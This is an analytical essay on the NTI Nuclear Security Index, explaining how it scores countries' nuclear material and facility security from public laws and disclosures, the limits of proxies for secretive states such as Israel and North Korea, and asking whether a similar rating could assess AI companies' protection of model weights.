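# The NTI Nuclear Security Index: rating secret security measures from public information, and whether it could be done for AI companies

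## What the Nuclear Security Index is and why it relies on public information

The NTI Nuclear Security Index (the NTI Index) is a public ranking of countries by the steps they take to protect nuclear material against theft and nuclear sites against sabotage. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-governmental organisation in the United States, has published seven editions since January 2012, the latest in September 2026. Its researchers work mainly from public sources, such as laws, regulations, government reports and the news, because governments keep secret most of what would help a thief or a saboteur, including most of what a rater would want to know.

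### What there is to steal or sabotage

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, which a reprocessing plant extracts from spent reactor fuel. Both are called weapons-usable nuclear material. The approximate amount that an explosive device requires, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, calls a "significant quantity", is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. NTI's *Findings* for the 2026 edition puts the global inventory of highly enriched uranium at more than 1,254,000 kilograms, about 50,000 times what a thief would need for one bomb. It puts Russia's stock of separated plutonium alone at 193,000 kilograms.

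Sabotage of a power reactor, a larger research reactor, a reprocessing plant or a pool of recently discharged fuel could release enough radiation to harm people well outside the site, even if nothing is stolen. War has made this danger less hypothetical, and NTI points to military attacks on the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine and the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates.

Employees, contractors or guards with legitimate access have played a part in nearly all documented thefts and acts of sabotage, according to NTI (2026). It cites the Doel power plant in Belgium, where a saboteur forced a reactor to shut down in 2014 and caused roughly €30 million of damage. After seven years, investigators concluded that an insider was responsible, but they never found enough evidence to charge anyone.

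### Why states keep the details secret

Defences lose much of their value once an attacker knows them. Roecker (2025), in *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment*, describes a US Army private who in 2020 planned an attack on his own unit before its move to a base in Turkey that houses American nuclear weapons. He posted classified details to an extremist Telegram channel, including the number of guards at the base and their weapons. A site-by-site security rating would need this kind of detail, which no government could safely let anyone publish.

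The Index leaves out the types of lock, the surveillance systems and the thickness of the walls at nuclear sites, however much they matter, because these details are not public. Economist Impact (2023), the research company that compiled the 2023 edition with NTI, explained this in its methodology. Some governments also classify their nuclear security regulations. Israel and North Korea publish none of theirs.

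In the first edition of the index, NTI distinguished details that would help an attacker from information that reassures other states. A government can publish the broad outlines of its security arrangements, declare how much material it holds and invite foreign experts to review its practice without revealing details that would help a thief. NTI (2012) looked for disclosures of this sort. It said it did not review the "guns, guards, and gates" at individual facilities, which it left to governments to evaluate. It also argued that a deliberate lack of transparency harms other countries, because a bomb made from one country's material could go off in another, and the second country would have no way to hold the first to account.

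The Index depends mostly on an assumption that Economist Impact states openly, that a country with the appropriate laws and regulations is more likely to have sound security at each of its sites than a country without them. This is plausible and modest, since it concerns likelihood and does not guarantee that any particular site is secure. But an outsider who reads a regulation requiring a guard at a gate cannot tell from it whether the guard is there on a given night.

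A design basis threat describes the attackers that a nuclear facility must be able to defeat, including their number, their weapons and any help they have from inside. Governments normally keep this description secret, but the rule requiring operators to use one is often public. NTI can therefore report that, among the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities, 13 countries and Taiwan do not require a regularly updated design basis threat. It cannot tell how many attackers the other 36 have planned for.

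An International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) mission overcomes that limit, but only for the people who take part. The IAEA arranges the mission at a country's request, and foreign experts confidentially review the country's nuclear security. They report to the host government, so outsiders may learn little more than that a mission took place, unless the government releases more. The 2023 Index scored countries from 0 to 5 on this item.

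### Who makes the Index and what it is for

Sam Nunn, a former US senator, and the media entrepreneur Ted Turner founded NTI in 2001 (NTI, 2026). NTI has always produced the Index with the research arm of the Economist Group, which was called the Economist Intelligence Unit in 2012, Economist Impact in 2023 and Economist Enterprise in 2026. For the first edition, NTI and a panel of outside experts decided what good security conditions consist of and which parts matter most, while the Economist researchers gathered the data and built the scoring model. Foundations have paid for at least some of the work. The MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation supported the first edition, and the Peter G. Peterson Foundation gave a grant for the 2023 edition.

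The 2026 panel has 14 members, who advise in a personal capacity. They include an adviser at Argentina's security ministry, an executive of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, a nuclear security officer from the office of Nigeria's national security adviser, and academics and consultants. A second group of 11 advised on political risk, and two specialists advised on cybersecurity. Several of these people work for governments or state bodies in countries that the Index ranks. The field is so small and closed that it would be hard to find enough knowledgeable people without such ties.

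In 2010, leaders from 47 countries met in Washington for the first Nuclear Security Summit and promised to improve the protection of nuclear material. They had not agreed which steps mattered most, and no international institution had a mandate to check what each country did afterwards. NTI proposed the Index as a public baseline against which anyone could measure progress. NTI hoped that governments would use the results to set priorities and reassure one another, and that publishing the rankings would push lagging countries to reform. Roger Howsley, then head of the World Institute for Nuclear Security, expected countries to want a higher rank and to find that they had to become more transparent to get it.

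If Howsley was right, the Index changes what it measures. This was part of the intention, but it makes scores harder to interpret. A country's score can rise because it has tightened its rules or because it has published rules it already had, and the two can look the same from outside. NTI would welcome either, but tighter rules matter much more for judging how hard a theft would be.

In the foreword to the first edition, Nunn hoped that an independent international body would eventually take over the job. None has, and NTI still describes its Index as the only independent and transparent assessment of its kind. However, NTI works closely with some of the governments it grades. Britain's energy department joined it in presenting the 2026 edition in Vienna, beside the IAEA's General Conference. NTI's announcement of the event, *Agenda for a New Era of Leadership* (2026), includes officials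 from Britain, Jordan and Senegal among the speakers. All three countries are among the 12 that the new edition praises as emerging leaders. This is not improper, since an organisation that wants reform has to talk to the people who can carry it out, but it does put NTI in a different position from an auditor.

### Three rankings and one assessment without ranks

The 2026 edition covers 175 countries and Taiwan and sorts them by what they have to protect.

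The first ranking assesses the risk of theft in the 22 countries that hold at least 1 kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material. This threshold is well below a significant quantity, so a country on the list does not necessarily have enough for a bomb. Each country receives a score from 0 to 100, based on questions about its stocks and sites, its security rules, its international commitments, its capacity to carry them out, and its political stability and corruption.

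The other 154 countries and areas have less than a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material or none at all. The Index ranks them separately on theft because smugglers could use their territory as a refuge, a staging ground or a transit route. Since they have little or no material to guard, they are scored on fewer questions, mostly about treaties, domestic law and the risk environment.

The third ranking concerns sabotage and covers 48 countries and areas with nuclear facilities, whether or not they also hold weapons-usable material. The United Arab Emirates came fourth in 2026, according to The National's *UAE ranks fourth globally for nuclear facility protection* (2026), even though NTI cites the country's Barakah plant as a target of military attack. A high rank reflects good rules and commitments, which do little to stop another state from firing at a reactor, so the ranking is not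 a list of the safest places to run one.

Alongside the rankings, NTI publishes an assessment of radioactive sources, the highly radioactive materials used in hospitals and industry. A terrorist could scatter these materials with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb", though they cannot produce a nuclear explosion. The assessment does not score or rank countries. It records, for example, that 54 countries and areas have no security requirements for such sources and that 90 keep no national register of them.

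### Seven editions, from 32 countries to 22

The first editions, titled Nuclear Materials Security Index, covered only theft. NTI added the sabotage ranking in 2016 and the assessment of radioactive sources in 2020, in *Losing Focus in a Disordered World*.

| Edition | Countries with 1 kg or more | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | 32 | First edition, on theft only |
| January 2014 | 25 | Seven countries off the list |
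| January 2016 | 24 | First sabotage ranking |
| September 2018 | 22 | Two more countries off the list |
| July 2020 | 22 | First assessment of radioactive sources |
| July 2023 | 22 | First finding that security conditions were getting worse |
| September 2026 | 22 | Largest fall in any country's score |

Ten countries left the list by removing all or most of their material. Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam did so before the second edition, Uzbekistan before the third, and Argentina and Poland before the fourth. These removals are the most concrete improvement in the Index's history, because the removed material can no longer be stolen from those countries.

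It is doubtful how much of this decline the Index caused. Most of the countries that left the list did so during the years of the Nuclear Security Summits, which ran from 2010 to 2016 and which NTI itself credits with a period of progress. The Index has continued since then, but the number of countries has stayed at 22. The easier cases probably also went first. In 2012, 14 of the 32 countries held less than 100 kilograms, and NTI already saw many of them as good candidates for removal.

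The amount of nuclear material can change even when the number of countries holding it stays the same. World stocks of highly enriched uranium have fallen by 6 percent since the 2023 edition, while France has added 32,900 kilograms of civil separated plutonium since 2020, enough for more than 4,000 weapons. NTI's *Falling Short in a Dangerous World* (2023) was the first edition to find conditions getting worse in the countries with nuclear material and facilities, partly because plutonium stocks were growing.

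### The 2026 results

Australia, which also led in 2012, ranks first among countries with weapons-usable material, with 92 points. Canada and Switzerland follow with 91 each. The United Kingdom scores highest among the states with nuclear weapons, at 82. The United States has 66 and China 65. Russia and Pakistan have 47 each, India has 37, Iran has 31, and North Korea is last with 25.

The American score fell by 10 points from 2023, more than any country had lost between editions, and Russia's fell by seven. The two countries hold 79 percent of the world's weapons-usable material. NTI (2026) attributes the American decline mainly to the erosion of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's independence, and also to the suspension of international cooperation. Both changes were public, and neither was a failure of physical security at a site. The Index can register such changes soon after they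 happen, but a decline in the quality of the guards could go unnoticed for years.

Economist Impact defined scores of 100 and 0 as the highest and lowest results possible under the Index's criteria, not as perfect security and no security. The criteria do not cover the locks and walls themselves. North Korea's score of 25 therefore does not mean that its plutonium is a quarter as safe as it could be. Its score is low partly because it publishes no regulations to assess. Scores printed in different editions are not directly comparable, because NTI revises the questions for each edition and then recalculates the old results to match.

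Companies that train advanced AI models also have something small enough to steal, the model weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The companies have their own reasons to keep their security measures secret, but governments and the public have reason to ask how good those measures are. What can outsiders learn about security measures that are meant to stay secret, and does the answer for nuclear states also apply to AI companies?

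## Choosing questions that outsiders can answer

NTI's researchers assess the protection of nuclear sites by looking at what a country's laws, regulations and licences require of site operators. For example, they score whether the rules require guards to practise for a break-in, as a substitute for knowing whether the guards could stop one.

In 2023 the theft ranking for countries with weapons-usable material had 74 questions, which NTI calls subindicators. They fall under 21 topics, or indicators, which are grouped into five categories. NTI's *EIU Methodology* (2020), which the Economist Intelligence Unit wrote, gives each question's wording and the points for each answer. For the 2023 edition, Economist Impact changed only a few questions about global norms. NTI kept the five categories in 2026 but rewrote some of the questions.

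### The five categories

The Quantities and Sites category covers how much nuclear material there is to steal and in how many places. Security and Control Measures, the largest category with 29 questions, covers the rules for guarding that material. Global Norms covers treaties, voluntary cooperation and what a country discloses. Domestic Commitments and Capacity assesses whether the country has turned its international promises into law and has a regulator to enforce it. Risk Environment covers conditions such as unrest and corruption, which could weaken security at any site.

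| Category | Question, as of 2023 | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and sites | How much weapons-usable material is in the country? | From 0 for 500 tonnes or more to 8 for less than 5 kilograms |
| Quantities and sites | How many sites hold at least a kilogram? | 0 for 100 or more, 1 for 11–99, 2 for 2–10, 3 for one |
| Quantities and sites | Is the total stock changing? | 0 if growing, 3 if unchanged, 4 if shrinking |
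| Global norms | Has the country joined the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material? | 1 for signing, 2 for ratifying |
| Global norms | Has it hosted an IPPAS mission? | From 1 for requesting or scheduling one to 5 for publishing the full report |
| Domestic commitments and capacity | How many of 117 nuclear security measures on a UN checklist has it adopted? | From 0 for fewer than 25 to 4 for 100 or more |
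| Domestic commitments and capacity | Does an independent agency regulate nuclear security? | 0 for no, 1 for yes |
| Risk environment | How high is the risk of serious social unrest in the next two years? | From 0 for very high to 4 for very low |
| Risk environment | Is there armed conflict? | From 0 where opponents control territory to 4 where there is none |

The bands for material are wide because many of the quantities are estimates. A country that cut its stock from 900 tonnes to 600 would still get 0 for quantity. A separate question gives full marks for a shrinking stock, but it measures only the direction of change, so a country that built up a few hundred kilograms of plutonium would get the same 0 as France, which has added far more.

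Treaty membership and UN records are the easiest things to check. The records come from the UN committee that monitors compliance with Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. The committee keeps a table of each country's measures, and researchers count the marks in it. The table can show that a country has a law against nuclear theft, but not whether its police have ever enforced it.

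The index rewards countries for being open about IPPAS missions as well as for hosting them. A country gets 2 points if it has ever hosted a mission, 3 if it did so in the past five years, and 4 if it also published a summary. A press release announcing the visit does not count as a summary. In 2023, the index added a point for requesting a mission. The expert panel recommended this partly because not every country is able to receive one.

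Until 2023, NTI relied on an existing Economist Intelligence Unit forecasting service to rate most of the risk environment. The service's analysts judged unrest, corruption and the quality of the bureaucracy for each country as a whole, without looking at nuclear sites in particular.

### The rules for guarding material

Researchers check whether operators must have physical protection to get a licence, and whether they must undergo on-site security reviews to keep it. They also check whether regulations require a design basis threat and regular updates to it. Each of these is worth 1 point. A country can earn 2 more points for testing, one if operators must evaluate their security against realistic threats and one if they must hold regular force-on-force exercises, in which one team plays the attackers and the guards try to stop them.

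Guards at the gate may not notice an employee who takes a few grams at a time. Accounting for the material defends against this, and NTI devotes five questions to it. Full marks require a legal basis with enforcement, accurate measurement with calibrated instruments, and an inventory at fixed intervals. The rules must also divide each site into zones, so that the operator can measure whatever enters or leaves each one, and give each zone a single custodian and a deputy. Operators must also check the identity of everyone who enters the protected area and record who has keys to its inner parts.

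The questions on insiders cover a country's rules for staff. A country gets 1 point each for requiring drug tests, background checks and checks of mental fitness. It gets 3 more points if these are repeated at least every two years, 2 if at least every five years, and 1 if less often. It is also scored on whether staff must report suspicious behaviour. For the most sensitive areas, it gets 1 point for requiring either a second person in the room or technical surveillance such as cameras, and 2 for requiring both. Training that helps employees recognise a colleague who may be planning a theft is worth up to 2 points.

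The index has only one question on transport, although NTI considers material in transit particularly vulnerable. Researchers check whether the country's own rules include the IAEA's transport recommendations, and give 2 points for the fifth revision or 1 for the fourth. This one question covers many separate requirements, because the IAEA document contains many. But a country that has put them into law gets the same score whether or not it follows them.

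If an attack succeeds, recovering the material may depend on the response. A country earns 2 points for requiring a trained response team on site and 1 point for requiring operators to report incidents to the police. It earns another point for requiring an armed team at any site with at least 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Countries with no site holding that much material get this point automatically. Researchers also look for police training, plans to protect nuclear sites in a disaster, and joint exercises between on-site and off-site teams. A country gets full marks for the exercises only if its rules require them at least once a year.

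The 2023 index had six questions on cybersecurity. They covered whether operators had to protect their facilities from cyberattacks in general and their sensitive digital systems in particular, and whether they needed tests, an incident response plan and an awareness programme for staff. The sixth covered whether the state had to include computer attacks in its threat assessment. Economist Impact gave credit only where the rules named nuclear facilities, so a law on the cybersecurity of all critical infrastructure received no credit, even if it applied to nuclear plants. Researchers therefore didn't have to guess how far a general law reached, but some countries probably looked less protected than they were.

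Security culture, meaning the attitudes and habits of the people at a site, is the hardest of the seven topics to observe from outside. NTI gives a point if the regulator uses the phrase "security culture" or "culture of security" in its regulations or annual report. If the country's language has separate words for security and safety, "safety culture" does not count, even if the regulator states that it includes security. NTI gives another point for requiring managers to assess their staff's attitudes, and up to 2 for requiring operators to name and train someone responsible for an aspect of security. A regulator could earn the first point by adding the phrase to its annual report, without any change in how people at nuclear sites behave.

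### From rules to practice

The assumption that good rules make good security more likely has two premises, that outsiders can see a country's rules and that those rules shape what operators do.

Outsiders can see most of the rules, but secrecy still affects the scores. For many of the security questions, the lowest answer is "No or information not publicly available", so a country with strict but classified rules can get the same 0 as a country with none. Economist Impact considered this appropriate because secrecy reduces other countries' confidence. That is a fair reason to mark down secretive governments, but it makes a 0 hard to interpret as a measure of security. Publication also counts twice, because NTI gives countries a separate point under global norms for publishing their regulations. Even published rules can be hard to find, because countries use terms as different as "IT systems"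 and "point of vital importance" for the computers that an attacker might target.

Whether operators follow rules depends largely on what happens to those who don't. The questions about licences, on-site reviews and an independent regulator are useful because they concern enforcement. An operator is more likely to follow a rule on vetting if an inspector will later read the personnel files and could recommend closing the site. But researchers learn only that the rules provide for inspections, not what the inspectors found. If a regulation requires a cybersecurity test every year, the country gets full marks for testing even if an operator repeats the same easy drill each time.

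The conclusion holds best for countries that are otherwise similar, but countries also differ in money, training and corruption, which the risk environment captures only roughly. A more basic problem is that a well-informed thief would choose the weakest site, and good rules may improve security at nearly all of a country's sites while leaving one store neglected. Scores built from national rules are therefore more useful for showing a government which rules it lacks than for predicting where a theft would succeed.

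Some countries probably have good practice without published rules. Economist Impact thought it more than likely that Israel had regulations on accounting for nuclear material, but scored it conservatively because it had published none. China's published rules did not clearly specify which checks personnel must undergo, so the researchers used the advice of experts on Chinese nuclear policy, who confirmed that its facilities vetted their staff. Taiwan's political status keeps it out of most treaties. The researchers gave it credit for following equivalent rules at home and, from 2014, for an agreement with the United States that binds it to the same standards. These decisions are defensible, but they depended on judgement that the questions were meant to make unnecessary.

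Outcome-based regulation causes a deeper problem, because the rules may be public and good and still not fit the questions. A traditional regulator prescribes methods, such as a drug test every two years. An outcome-based regulator sets out what the operator's defences must achieve, such as withstanding a certain kind of armed attack or cyberattack, and lets the operator decide how. Supporters argue that operators then take more responsibility for security and can adapt quickly when threats change, whereas prescriptive rules often lag behind.

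A question that outsiders can answer can fit a country's practice badly, as the one on vetting shows. NTI gives points according to the length of the interval between tests, but some countries have replaced tests at fixed intervals with what they call continuous vetting. Everyone at the site learns to watch for changes in colleagues' behaviour and report them, and a report leads to a formal check. Colleagues who see each other every day may well notice trouble sooner than a test every two years would. But continuous vetting has no fixed interval, so on a literal reading of the question it would score 0.

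Economist Impact settled these cases one by one in 2023, after countries told it that they used outcome-based rules. It also discussed with the expert panel how to reward this approach in cybersecurity, and expected the issue to affect the ranking more over time. Case-by-case scoring treats such countries more fairly than a literal reading of the question would, but outsiders can no longer work out the score from the published question alone. The evidence is also weaker, because if the law states only the goal, the actual measures are in the operator's security plan, which is normally secret.

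### Why so many answers are yes or no

Of the 74 questions in the 2023 theft ranking, 31 had only two possible answers. Many of the others were yes-or-no questions with an extra point for a stricter version of the rule. Economist Impact preferred this format because it leaves less room for opinion, which matters in a ranking that governments will want to dispute. Two teams reading the same regulation are more likely to agree on whether it requires a cyber incident plan than on whether the country's cybersecurity deserves 6 or 7 out of 10.

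But two teams can agree on an answer that reveals little. Anyone who searches an annual report for "security culture" will get the same result, but that result is poor evidence of how guards behave. The format also hides differences in quality. One sentence requiring operators to protect themselves from cyberattacks earns the same point as fifty pages of detailed requirements. The other five cybersecurity questions capture some of these differences, but only the ones someone thought to ask about.

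Yes-or-no questions are hardest to justify for things that come in degrees. NTI defined a regulator as independent if it could make decisions effectively free from pressure by other political bodies, both in routine work and in crises. Few regulators are wholly free or wholly controlled, but the answer had to be yes or no. Under the 2023 weights, that one answer was worth almost 8 points out of 100, more than all the cybersecurity questions together. The American score fell in 2026, which NTI blames mainly on the regulator's loss of independence.

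Elsewhere, yes-or-no questions can count for too little. Researchers add up the points within each topic, so a question with more possible scores has more influence. A duty to report suspicious colleagues is worth 1 point and the frequency of vetting is worth 3, although it is far from obvious that frequent vetting protects a site three times as well. Economist Impact corrected for this in its questions on terrorism by giving the yes-or-no question about a domestic threat 8 points instead of 1, so that the other questions, worth 4 points each, would not dominate the score.

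Simple questions do have an advantage for a campaigning organisation, because governments can see from them what to do next. Before the 2026 edition, NTI offered an online tool that showed each country how many points it would gain from particular reforms. In one example, a country could gain 2 points by completing its rules on insiders, 1 by completing its rules on cybersecurity, and 3 by publishing more about its security and hosting foreign reviews. A government that wanted a better rank at the least expense might reasonably start by publishing more.

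### Disputes over which questions belong

NTI leaves out secret details, such as locks and walls, so the Index covers only part of some topics. For example, researchers score whether rules require cameras in the inner areas of a site, but not how good the cameras are or whether anyone watches the screens. The Index also does not directly address nuclear safety, disarmament, smuggling or the spread of nuclear weapons to more states.

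Indian analysts have objected to some of NTI's questions, including one that penalises a country for having many nuclear sites. A large nuclear programme needs many sites, and a government cannot recover the lost points by guarding them well. NTI justifies the question by saying that more sites and more frequent transport create more chances for a breach. This is true, and the question gives governments a reason to bring scattered material together. In 2020 NTI counted a military base as one site no matter how many of its buildings held material.

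The disagreement comes from combining two different things in one score. The number of sites indicates how much a country has to protect, and most of the security questions concern how carefully its rules protect it. Anyone worried about theft needs to know both, but the combined score is unfair to countries with large programmes when it is used to grade a government's diligence.

The number of sites has only a small effect on a country's score. Under the 2023 weights, a country that went from several dozen sites to one would have gained less than 2 points out of 100 on that question. But countries also lose points in the same category for large stocks, processing plants, transport and growth, and the whole category was worth 19 points. On transport, a state with nuclear weapons got 0, while a state without them that moved material got 1. India's objection is therefore stronger against the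 whole category than against the question about sites.

The other complaint concerns the World Institute for Nuclear Security, which NTI helped to found. Countries receive a point if they have given the institute money or help in kind within the previous two years. This is one of nine voluntary actions, along with contributing to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund and sending a minister to the IAEA's nuclear security conference. NTI gives full marks for any six of the nine, so a country can get full marks without supporting the institute. For a country with fewer than six, supporting it was worth about 0.7 of a point in 2023, far too little to explain India's low rank. Still, the analysts are right that it looks bad for NTI to reward governments for supporting an institute it helped to create. NTI could drop the question with almost no effect on the ranking.

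### What changed in 2026

The new edition may intensify the argument about large nuclear programmes. NTI now asks whether a country has enrichment or reprocessing plants, reprocesses its spent fuel, sends it abroad for reprocessing, or runs reactors on plutonium-based fuel. It also looks for progress towards permanent disposal of spent fuel. There are strong security reasons for these questions, because reprocessing produces the separated plutonium that a thief would want. But India's long-term energy plans depend on reprocessing and plutonium fuel, and its government is unlikely to accept that the questions are only about security. NTI may have eased the argument in one respect, by no longer counting military sites. Its description of the 2026 theft ranking refers to the number and types of civil sites, while earlier editions counted military sites as well.

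Other changes bring the questions somewhat closer to practice. Countries now get extra credit for rules that require regular testing of security plans and systems against realistic threats. Testing shows how a written plan works with actual guards and equipment, so a duty to test is better evidence of security in practice than a duty to have a plan. The test results remain secret. NTI also rewrote the cybersecurity questions to reflect current methods of protecting digital systems and the risk that an attacker could get in through a supplier.

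The index added questions on global norms in response to the wars around Zaporizhzhia and Barakah. One is whether a country has ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which restricts attacks on nuclear power stations. Another is whether it supports the IAEA's principles for nuclear safety and security during armed conflict. The answers are easy to find, but they show a government's stated position more than the danger to its own reactors, which depends mostly on its enemies.

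NTI made a more useful change to how it scores the risk environment. Until 2023, analysts rated armed conflict and violent unrest for a whole country, so fighting in a remote border region could lower the score of a state whose nuclear sites were all far away. In 2026, researchers scored conflicts and violent demonstrations by their distance from nuclear facilities, using locations from sources such as the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data dataset. Another team could repeat this more easily than it could reproduce an analyst's forecast. However, the new method gives less warning, because the older questions looked two years ahead and the event data cover only violence that has already broken out.

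## Collecting evidence and scoring countries that disclose little

Most of the questions in the Index can be answered from public documents. For the 2023 edition, researchers at Economist Impact read those documents, drafted scores and asked governments to correct them. This worked for countries that publish their rules or answer questions about them. Some countries with nuclear weapons do little of either, so the researchers had to decide how to score undisclosed measures.

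### From laws to country experts

The research ran mostly from June 2022 to February 2023, and Economist Impact accepted new information until April. It had access to more than 900 country experts and regional specialists. Many spoke the local language, which mattered because the main sources were national laws, regulations and licensing conditions.

Official reports were harder to judge, since a government can call almost any speech a progress report, so NTI and Economist Impact agreed on strict criteria. A country got credit only for a statement made in connection with an international or regional conference on nuclear security, and the statement had to describe specific steps from the previous two years, such as passing a law or removing material. Announcing the ratification of a treaty was not enough. The researchers could check ratifications themselves, because the UN and the IAEA keep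 public lists of who has joined each treaty.

Nobody outside government has a complete list of nuclear material, because most countries do not declare everything they hold, least of all what is inside weapons. Economist Impact combined the civil stocks that governments declare through the IAEA with estimates from two research groups, the Institute for Science and International Security and the International Panel on Fissile Materials. If a source gave a range, its researchers took the midpoint, so 5 to 10 kilograms became 7.5. They counted material in the country where it was stored, even if another country owned it. They had even less information about the number of sites, so they made their own estimates.

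To decide whether a stock was growing, the researchers looked at what the country had done over the past four years, such as dismantling weapons, stopping reprocessing or converting research reactors to less enriched fuel. Some stocks rise and fall as power reactors use up plutonium fuel, and the researchers recorded these as unchanged. This is sensible, but it means that even a question about quantity depends partly on judgement.

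The researchers also used academic work and local and international news, and NTI lists interviews with experts among the sources. The political risk ratings came from a forecasting service whose analysts used both open and closed sources, so the 2023 Index was not based entirely on public evidence. Nobody outside the service could retrace how an analyst rated Pakistan's bureaucracy, for example, though anyone can look up whether Pakistan has joined a treaty.

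### Asking governments to check their scores

NTI calls the next step data confirmation. In early December 2022, the researchers sent draft scores to the 49 governments with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material, nuclear facilities that a saboteur might attack, or both. For each score, an official could agree or propose another answer and justify it. The researchers contacted the official again if the reply was unclear. They also used this step to ask about rules they could not find. A government with classified regulations could describe them in general terms, and the researchers could take that into account.

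Governments had three and a half months to reply, until mid-March 2023, and 26 of the 49 did. They included only 10 of the 22 countries with weapons-usable material: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom was the only nuclear-armed country that replied. The United States and Russia, which hold most of the world's weapons-usable material, did not.

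Participation was better in earlier editions. NTI (2012) reported that it had offered briefings to all 32 countries with material for the first edition, and that more than half of them reviewed their data. For the 2020 edition, NTI (2020) reported that 27 of 49 governments replied, including 13 of the 22 with material. China, France and the United States all took part. In 2023 the total fell only to 26, but the number of nuclear-armed states that replied fell from four to one. NTI's overview of the 2026 edition does not give the number of replies.

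Judging by NTI's 2026 results, which include each country's change since 2023, the ten countries that replied in 2023 had the ten highest scores that year. Britain was tenth with 77, just ahead of the United States, which did not reply and scored 76. Replying may raise a score, but governments with good published rules are also probably more willing to reply, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the scores alone. The American result suggests that a country loses little by not replying if its rules are already public, though it loses much more if they are secret.

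Corrections are also likely to favour the countries that make them. Officials have an incentive to point out a regulation that the researchers missed, but not to report a point their country didn't deserve. Data confirmation therefore corrects more of the errors that lower a score than of those that raise it, and it does so only for countries that take part.

Governments' replies are not always reliable. In a few cases in 2023, a government contradicted what it had told the researchers for an earlier edition. Economist Impact asked the government to explain the discrepancy. If it got no answer, it did more research and sometimes made what it considered a reasonable assumption. It could catch these contradictions only because it had earlier answers to the same questions. When a government describes a secret rule for the first time, the researchers have little to compare its answer with, so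 they could miss an error or exaggeration.

Transparency International, which rates the risk of corruption in countries' defence sectors, has a stricter policy. It lets governments comment on its findings but includes only comments grounded in evidence, most often about a new or forthcoming law that its assessor had missed. The same policy would make NTI's scores easier to check, but NTI would learn less about classified rules, which are part of the reason it asks governments. It would be better to accept what governments say about these rules and mark the scores that depend on it.

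### A zero or a substitute

If a government neither published its rules nor replied, the researchers used a proxy, something they could observe that was a plausible substitute for the missing information. If there was no plausible proxy, they gave the government a zero. Economist Impact described China, Iran, Israel and North Korea as particularly hard to score. China and Iran publish some of their regulations but keep others confidential, Israel does not publicly acknowledge its nuclear programme, and North Korea lets outsiders see almost nothing of its sites.

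For Iran, Israel and North Korea, the researchers used military sophistication as a proxy for the physical protection of nuclear sites. In these countries the armed forces, or in Israel's case a civil defence force, are mainly responsible for guarding the sites. The scale ran from 0, for a country that invests nothing in military research and has very old or obsolete equipment, to 4, for one with huge investment and new, highly sophisticated equipment. The researchers used this score for the whole topic of physical protection, in place of the separate questions about licences, reviews, design basis threats and testing.

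The maximum for physical protection was 5, so a country scored by proxy could not get full marks. Economist Impact thought a state that gives others so little information should not get them. But the penalty was small compared with what most countries could earn from their rules. In 2026, only 12 of 50 countries required both realistic threat-based evaluations and regular force-on-force exercises. Under the 2023 scoring, the other 38 could have earned at most 4 points from their rules, so a country with a very advanced army could match or beat them without publishing anything.

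Military sophistication is a weak guide to the security of a nuclear store. A country that develops advanced aircraft can probably afford good fences and trained guards, but it may not have put them at every site. An advanced army can also have disloyal soldiers, such as the US Army private who revealed the number of guards at a base in Turkey. Judging by military sophistication can also make security look worse than it is, because a poor state with old tanks may still post its most trusted troops around its plutonium if few things matter more to its rulers.

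The researchers also assumed that a military in charge of nuclear material imposes strict rules of its own, so they gave all three countries credit for security during transport, emergency response, armed response and police training. They gave Israel and North Korea credit for vetting staff for the same reason. They did not need this assumption for Iran, which publishes its vetting rules. Only Israel received some credit for cybersecurity, because a unit of its armed forces defends the country's critical computer systems.

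These assumptions are reasonable for soldiers' usual work. It would be surprising if Israel had no armed force ready to respond to an attack on its main nuclear site. Economist Impact did not extend the assumptions to accounting for nuclear material, because the people who guard material do not normally measure and record it. It had no documents or suitable proxy for Israel's accounting, so it gave Israel a zero.

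For some other questions, the researchers asked experts or used secondary sources. These questions covered testing, vetting and security culture in China, vetting and insider awareness programmes in Russia, and material accounting in North Korea. The researchers could not get any expert opinion on Israel. North Korea could therefore earn points for accounting in a way that Israel could not, although North Korea is no more open. The difference came from which experts were available and willing to help.

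### How Israel got its points

Israel's profile in the 2020 edition shows how these rules combine. NTI (2020) gave Israel 57 out of 100 overall and 44 for security and control measures. The scores for the seven security topics fit the methods that Economist Impact described three years later.

| Security topic | Israel's score in 2020, out of 100 | Probable basis |
|---|---|---|
| On-site physical protection | 80 | Military sophistication, 4 points of 5 |
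| Accounting for material | 0 | No published rules and no proxy |
| Insider threats | 27 | Assumed vetting, 3 points of 11 |
| Transport | 100 | Assumed military control |
| Response to an attack | 75 | Mostly assumed military control |
| Cybersecurity | 13 | Assumed basic protection, 1 point of 8 |
| Security culture | 0 | No published rules and no proxy |

Israel has no published regulations that could have earned it any of these points. The seven scores differ widely, which an average doesn't show. They make Israel appear excellent at transporting nuclear material and incapable of accounting for it, but neither result is based on observations at an Israeli site.

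The security category made up 27 percent of the total under the 2023 weights, which also reproduce Israel's 2020 total, so Israel's 44 in that category contributed about 12 of its 57 points. With its other category scores unchanged, Israel's total would have been about 45 if NTI had given a zero for every security rule it could not see, and about 72 if Israel's secret rules met every criterion in the category. NTI's evidence was consistent with any total between those two.

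A range of 27 points is large in this ranking. In 2026, only 20 points separated Germany, in seventh place with 81, from South Africa, in 16th with 61. A range would be less striking than a single score, but it would show readers how much of the result depends on how NTI scores undisclosed information. NTI could also print ranges for North Korea and for the secret parts of China's and Iran's rules.

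### Whether secrecy deserves a low score

Economist Impact argued that secretive governments should be marked down because secrecy lowers other countries' confidence. It put the burden on Israel to show that it had systems for accounting for nuclear material. NTI had set out the principle in 2012, when Deepti Choubey, one of the leaders of the first Index, said that countries have a responsibility to secure their material and to keep assuring the rest of the world that it is not at risk of theft.

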